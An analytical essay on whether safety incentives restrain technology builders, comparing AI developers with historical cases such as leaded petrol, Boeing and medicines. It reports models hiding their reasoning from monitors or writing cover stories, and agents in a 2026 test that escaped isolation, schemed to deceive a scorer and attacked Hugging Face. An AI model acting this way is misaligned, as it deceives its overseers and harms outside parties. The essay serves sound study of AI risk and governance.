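Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch a model that is planning something it shouldn't. A developer could accidentally damage this check if it meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but applied the penalty to the written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking the same shortcuts without mentioning them.

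Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found much the same effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They deliberately penalised a model for writing out plans to cheat on coding tasks, and it learned to hide its intentions and often went on cheating. They advise developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

A developer who checked only the written reasoning would think such a model was improving and could count the penalty as a success. The knowledge condition would then fail because of a measure intended to make the model safer.

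Models may also hide their reasoning even without such a penalty. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes left out their reasoning entirely or written a cover story for the people monitoring them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can break into software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

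Some of the tasks in the test were impossible by mistake, and agents that received them started looking for ways to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task. But the agents expected the automatic scorer to check how they had reached their answers, so they spent days on schemes to deceive it, one of which led to the attack. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check, and the simple cheat would have worked.

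METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they joined in anyway. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the other agents. The attack wound down on 12 July after many of the agents' runs had ended, and METR does not know why so many ended at once.

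OpenAI gained nothing from any of this, so it was an accident of the same kind as the Morris worm. LeCun blames the year's incidents on leaky sandboxes, and this sandbox did leak. A more secure one would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents inside it would still have tried to deceive the scorer.

The investigation had limits. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says that any redaction important to the conclusions is noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its findings. But unlike airline crash investigators, METR needed the company's invitation, and it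 admits that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions.

Other developers had similar problems that summer. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and others also got out of test environments, and that some hacked real systems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. One other leading developer had already disclosed such a pause. This is fairly quick correction, as the moderate version of the incentive argument predicts. Amodei worries that it may not stay quick enough. He fears that in six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over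 the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made a stronger promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, which set out safety levels with stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer quotes the passage that required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the pause covered releasing models as well as developing them.

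On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this promise with a more flexible policy. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, for example, but this did not prove that they could help someone make a weapon. Slower studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared.
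- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described the highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's policy puts more weight on competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company still recommends strict measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Semafor quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

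Anthropic's policy also states that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company gave up its pledge because of what it expected its rivals to do, so the condition about all actors can fail before any rival has skimped on safety.

Anthropic now makes different commitments for different situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it has a significant lead |
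| Every close competitor has strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has one much better safeguard at a similar cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay, though it "would strongly consider" a pause |

In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team that knows its rivals' progress takes safety precautions only in proportion to its lead. These commitments follow much the same pattern, and are weakest in a close race against a careless rival, when the danger is greatest.

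Other developers have similar clauses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework presents some of its measures as recommendations for the industry, because they would protect society only if every relevant developer adopted them.

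There is a decent argument for such clauses. If a reckless company releases a dangerous system, a careful company's restraint may protect hardly anyone. But each company has to judge its rivals' safeguards from outside, and it has a commercial reason to find them weak.

### Models held back

Anthropic has paused or delayed its work several times since it dropped the pledge. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was too good at finding security flaws. In June it released Claude Fable 5, which it described as similarly capable, with strict safeguards on biology and computer security. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the government ordered restrictions on the model within days. The two-month delay was short, but it may have given Anthropic enough time to build the safeguards. The government's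 order suggests that it doubted they were sufficient.

On 30 November Amodei announced further restrictions. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) and had limited its own employees' use of one model. CyberScoop quotes him describing "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". The article reports a six-week delay to the latest model, with more to follow if safety work has not made enough progress by January. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026) reports that the company postponed training its next flagship model until January.

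Anthropic had first sold shares to the public eleven days earlier, so it had a strong reason to please investors. This is some of the best evidence that a developer will give up revenue for safety, though it is also consistent with self-interest, since another break-in could cost more than six weeks of sales.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name the algorithms or describe the methods, and the companies told the US government before the public. Publishing the methods would have impressed other researchers but also helped criminals. The companies were right to withhold them, though this was a small sacrifice compared with delaying a product. Since both companies found such weaknesses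 independently, a less scrupulous developer might find them too.

Customers also give developers a reason to make models reliable. A business that lets an AI agent write its software does not want one that passes tests by cheating. Amodei describes a similar effect in hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and finds those companies then take more interest in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

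His evidence is mostly his own experience, but Anthropic's commercial success at least shows that a reputation for safety need not ruin a company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) considered Anthropic to be winning the AI race in September. As with Waymo, it is hard to say how much safety contributed to that success. Customers also mainly want a model that is reliable for them, and have less reason to care what it does to other people.

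Amodei doesn't think these pressures are enough, and he has asked for a law. CyberScoop reports that he would accept limits on the computing power available for AI research. He prefers a rule that blocks companies from training or releasing new models until matching safeguards exist, because it would reward them for building safer technology. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk responded favourably to his earlier proposal to slow down. Competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing on a slower pace without the government's help. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry's leader decide how to police it.

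### Lawsuits and investigations

AI has not caused a catastrophe. According to Amodei, nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face and the economic damage was minimal. This is reassuring about the systems of 2026, but it is little evidence for or against the leaders' estimates of the risk. If the chance of a catastrophe were 20 per cent over twenty years, spread evenly, the chance of avoiding one in the first three years would be about 97 per cent.

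California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, about four months after the attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times. The makers of leaded petrol and PFOA went decades before facing anything similar, so the timing condition looks much stronger here. The cost condition is harder to judge, because no court has yet ruled on what OpenAI owes. If damages reflect only the harm that occurred, they may be small.

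Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued five developers in San Francisco to block further work on the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the suit cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Using those warnings in court is fair, but it also gives executives a reason to stop making them. DuPont's lawyers saw a similar legal risk with PFOA and taught employees what not to write down.

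Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover, which would be a serious cost even without many victims. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the attack on Hugging Face may fall outside the law because it began as a test.

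## How much these cases can show about misaligned AI

Historians and reporters recorded most of the cases, from steamboat boilers to the attack on Hugging Face, because something went wrong, so the cases leave out nearly all the harmless products. The same sixteen disasters would appear in the record whether they came from 20 products or 20,000. These cases can therefore refute the strong version of the incentive argument, but they can't test the moderate version.

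The best-known collection of this kind, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, has the same weakness, and its editors knew it. Its two volumes (2001 and 2013) deal mostly with dangers people were warned about and did nothing to prevent, as did every case in the first. While preparing that volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, where a government had restricted something harmless, but received no suitable ones.

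### Alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner try to fill this gap in the second volume. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, they collected 88 cases in which somebody had accused a government of overreacting. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67 per cent confidence, that the risk was not real.

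| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone loss |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Teflon |
| No regulator acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precautions would have created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Critics were still calling ozone loss a false alarm in 1994. Others said the same of Teflon in 2004, eight years before an independent panel linked PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, to six diseases.

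Only four of the 88 cases were false alarms, but that result depends on how one treats the disputed cases. Among the 32 cases clearly judged real or false, one in eight was a false alarm. If all the disputed risks were also false alarms, the total would be 36 of the 88, or 41 per cent. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, raised a similar objection to an earlier version of the review, arguing that its criteria could label even a nonexistent risk as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

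False alarms can also do harm. After the influenza outbreak at Fort Dix in 1976, the US government vaccinated about 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. It stopped the vaccinations after receiving reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people.

The review gives some support for taking warnings seriously, since few of the alleged false alarms were clearly false. But it can't be used to estimate how many products are harmful, because most products never prompt a warning.

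### How often medicines turn out to be harmful

Medicines offer a better estimate, because companies need approval for each new one and regulators keep a list. Canada approved 528 new active substances between 1990 and 2009. According to *How safe are new drugs?*, 22 (4.2 per cent) later left the market, 19 for safety reasons. *Drug safety* puts the rate of safety withdrawals in developed countries at about 2 per cent since the 1960s. Raw counts of removals can mislead, because companies also drop medicines that no longer sell. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) counts 166 medicines removed in the United States since 1955. Regulators withdrew 78 of them, and the makers discontinued the other 88, often for commercial reasons.

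These rates fit the moderate version's claim that harm is rare, but the evidence on how quickly people correct it is less encouraging. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) measured the time between the first report of a harmful reaction and the first withdrawal in any country. The median was six years, or three for medicines launched after 1960. Only 43 of the 462 medicines were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

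Medicines are also a special case because a company usually has to test a new one on patients and convince a regulator before selling it. A rate of 2 per cent is therefore good evidence for the conditional version of the incentive argument, but it doesn't show much about what builders would do if nobody checked their work.

### Technologies that people left unbuilt

Selection also hides cases where people held back. Matthijs Maas points out in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that weapons nobody built tend to become obscure footnotes, so people underestimate how often states show restraint. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

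The doomsday machine is the clearest success for the incentive argument. In a text reprinted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined a $10 billion device "whose only function is to destroy all human life". An essay hosted by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW recounts that Kahn thought such a machine feasible and relatively cheap, but obviously undesirable. In 1961 he was sure that neither superpower had built one or would. Time magazine reported a physicist's view that both could already build something close to it. The superpowers seem to have had the ability but not a good enough reason.

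Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on American nuclear war plans, later argued that ordinary nuclear arsenals amounted to a doomsday machine, because smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to starve most of humanity. Scientists disagree about how severe this effect would be. If Ellsberg was right, the lack of an incentive kept governments from building a machine designed to kill everyone, but not from creating much the same danger as a side effect of weapons they wanted.

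Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, are a more ordinary example. *Death Dust*, by Meyer, Bidgood and Potter, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union developed and tested them, then gave them up. In an article for the European Leadership Network, the same researchers attribute the decision to give them up to technical, economic, bureaucratic and military reasons, and call the outcome "by no means preordained". A weak incentive probably helped end the programs, but only after both countries had built and tested the weapons.

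People sometimes hold back even when there is a lot to gain. The research group AI Impacts studies such cases in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for people who gave up a valuable technology because of harm it might do to others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* discusses three:

- Geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost. Opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has prevented most of the research.
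- Nuclear power could save some countries tens of billions of dollars a year. Public opposition led to bans in some places and costly safety rules in others.
- Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought Covid-19 vaccines more than a month earlier. Medical ethics boards rarely allow them.

In all three cases, norms and regulators restrained people more than the fear of paying for harm did. Regulators get blamed for approving something dangerous but get little credit for approving something useful, so they have reason to be cautious. A manager with a bonus for launching on time has the opposite incentive.

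However, it is unclear whether the people who held back could have kept much of the value. A vaccine maker might earn little extra by finishing a month sooner, even if society gained billions. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists other candidates, such as human genetic engineering, but AI Impacts has not investigated them.

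People also disagree about whether the restraint was wise. AI Impacts reports that safety oversight made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build, and its writer thinks the current rules are a grave mistake. Hansen and Tickner, replying to similar complaints, say that orders for new plants were falling sharply before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, mainly for financial reasons, and that radioactive waste was a real problem.

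### Which conditions failed

The table below applies the five conditions to each case at the time of the harm or, for airliners and self-driving cars, over the whole period. "Held" means a condition seems to have been true of the main builders, or at least that no evidence suggests otherwise. "Disputed" means it was only partly true or the evidence conflicts. Strictly speaking, the condition about all actors fails whenever any other condition fails for any builder, so the last column covers only whether other people undid a careful builder's precautions or made them too expensive.

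| Case | Knowledge | Cost | Timing | Decision-makers | All actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Disputed | Disputed | Held | Disputed | Disputed |
| Leaded petrol | Disputed | Failed | Failed | Held | Disputed |
| CFCs | Failed | Failed | Failed | Held | Failed |
| PFOA | Disputed | Failed | Failed | Held | Held |
| African honeybees | Disputed | Failed | Failed | Held | Failed |
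| Influenza of 1977 | Disputed | Failed | Failed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Morris worm | Failed | Failed | Held | Held | Held |
| Mortgage securities | Failed | Disputed | Held | Disputed | Failed |
| Knight Capital | Failed | Held | Held | Held | Held |
| Airliners in general | Held | Disputed | Held | Held | Held |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Failed | Held | Held | Failed | Failed |
| Self-driving cars | Held | Disputed | Held | Held | Disputed |
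| Facebook's feed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Disputed | Disputed |
| GPT-4o update | Failed | Disputed | Held | Held | Held |
| Character.AI | Disputed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Failed | Disputed | Held | Disputed | Failed |

The weakest points are the conditions that a company knows about the danger and that it would bear the cost of the harm. Each condition clearly held in only two of the 16 cases, and no case clearly met both. Knight Capital and Boeing had a great deal to lose but did not understand the danger in time. Airlines and the makers of self-driving cars knew that crashes kill people, but it is unclear how much of the harm they would have paid for without regulators.

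The timing condition failed in seven cases, and the cost condition failed in all seven. This overlap is partly logical, since a builder that never bears the cost cannot bear it soon. Delay also makes harm harder to trace to a company. But a quick penalty doesn't help if the builder can't see the danger, and the knowledge condition failed in six of the nine cases where timing held. The condition on decision-makers clearly failed only at Boeing and Character.AI. It did not clearly fail at DuPont, because polluting was in the company's interest in 1984 and its managers shared that interest.

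Someone else could reasonably mark several of these cases differently, and the choice of cases affects the pattern. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* repeats an earlier conclusion that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. That may be true, but the agency mostly chose cases with early warnings, where some information was available. Accidents like Knight Capital's often come with no warning that anyone recognises.

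In the cases where safety was profitable, victims were easy to see, and someone outside the company could find the cause and impose a penalty quickly. Airlines and self-driving car companies also needed permission to operate, so a regulator could stop them before any court ruled. Hartford's boiler inspectors had their own company's money at stake, and careful builders benefited from rules that also bound their competitors.

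### Why AI might be safer than the earlier technologies

An AI disaster that killed everyone would kill its builders too. The makers of leaded petrol faced no comparable risk, so self-interest might restrain AI builders more than it restrained them. The doomsday machine suggests that self-interest does restrain people when the danger is certain and the device has little other use. It is less reliable when people want the product and think a disaster unlikely, as steamboat engineers did each time they kept the fires burning at a landing.

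Developers can also change software much faster than anyone could phase out a refrigerant. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, while ending the legal production of CFCs took 36 years from the first warning. But this advantage depends on the developer keeping control of the model, because nobody can be sure of recalling every copy once the developer releases its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI spreads cheaply after such a release.

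Grace and Carlsmith both accept that misbehaviour can also make the product worse. Drivers could not see what leaded petrol did to children, but customers will often notice when an AI agent ignores instructions. However, they may like some faults and never notice others.

Grace also questions whether misaligned AI would be so dangerous. Some researchers argue that human values are fragile, so an AI system that lacked just one of them could create a terrible future. She compares this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. Systems that learn from many pictures of faces almost never leave out the nose, and systems that learn values from examples might come similarly close to human values. She admits that this argument would fail if a system only pretended to have learned the right values.

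What happened at DuPont and Boeing can't settle that question. The historical cases are evidence about whether builders would hold back a dangerous AI system. Someone could reject the incentive argument completely and still expect AI to be safe for Grace's reasons.

### Why AI might be more dangerous

An AI system may recognise a test and hide its aims, which a cracked boiler cannot do in a cold-water test. This makes the knowledge condition, already one of the weakest in the table, even harder to meet.

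Correction could be harder too. Carlsmith points out that the damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is passive. Radioactive contamination is difficult to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to stop people from removing it. Influenza and the African bees multiplied without any plan, and people still could not recall them. A system that wanted power would have a reason to resist correction, and might plan better than the people trying to contain it.

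Carlsmith notes that a more intelligent species doesn't always control a less intelligent one. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Humans can also shape the AI systems they build, unlike chimpanzees, which did nothing to steer human evolution.

There may also be much less time to correct problems with AI. Regulators took a median of three years to withdraw newer medicines, even though doctors were reporting side effects, while the Morris worm overloaded computers within hours. And if an AI system caused a catastrophe, there might be no court left to make anyone pay damages, which is why Hanson and Weil want to penalise near misses.

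The examples of restraint are weaker guides to AI than they first appear. Maas observes that people found it easier to give up a technology when it took many years of work to become profitable, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these features are weak or absent in AI. AI Impacts adds that inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, but may struggle to tell a data centre training an AI model from one updating a search engine. AI Impacts also expects companies to keep more of the value of AI than they could have from nuclear power or geoengineering, so the temptation to build it is probably stronger.

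AI is often compared to nuclear weapons because both could cause a global catastrophe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, finds that researchers consistently point to differences that limit how far the rules for one can apply to the other. The review still finds some value in the history, because officials once seriously considered giving up national control over atomic energy, which is a precedent for equally ambitious proposals for AI.

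### From survivable harm to extinction

The risks of most earlier technologies grew with the number of units in use. Two nuclear plants produce roughly twice as much waste as one, so a society can tolerate a low rate of failure. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case even nuclear power's level of safety would not be enough.

Suppose developers released 100 powerful AI systems and matched the record of approved medicines, so that about two were seriously harmful. With medicines, two would be withdrawn and patients could keep using the other 98. But if either of the two harmful AI systems could end civilisation, the benefits of the other 98 would not make up for that risk.

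Every harm in the table left survivors who could investigate it and change the rules. We can still use these cases to test the claim about incentives, because builders decide whether to release a product before anyone knows how much harm it will do. Once the possible damages exceed everything a company owns, a larger disaster does not increase the amount it can expect to pay. There is little reason to think that the financial pressures seen at DuPont or Character.AI would disappear if the potential harm were greater.

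To cause human extinction, AI systems would have to become capable enough to overpower humanity, have a reason to do so, and succeed despite resistance. The cases involving boilers, chemicals and banks don't test any of these steps. The absence of past extinctions is also little reassurance, because anyone looking back would find that humanity had survived, whether the earlier risks were tiny or large.

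LeCun could reply that people take special care when everyone's life is at stake. The historical cases cannot rule this out, although Boeing and the banks show that companies can be careless even when they have a great deal to lose. The behavior of AI developers is more direct evidence. Their leaders warn of a catastrophe and have delayed some models, but they continue to build AI.
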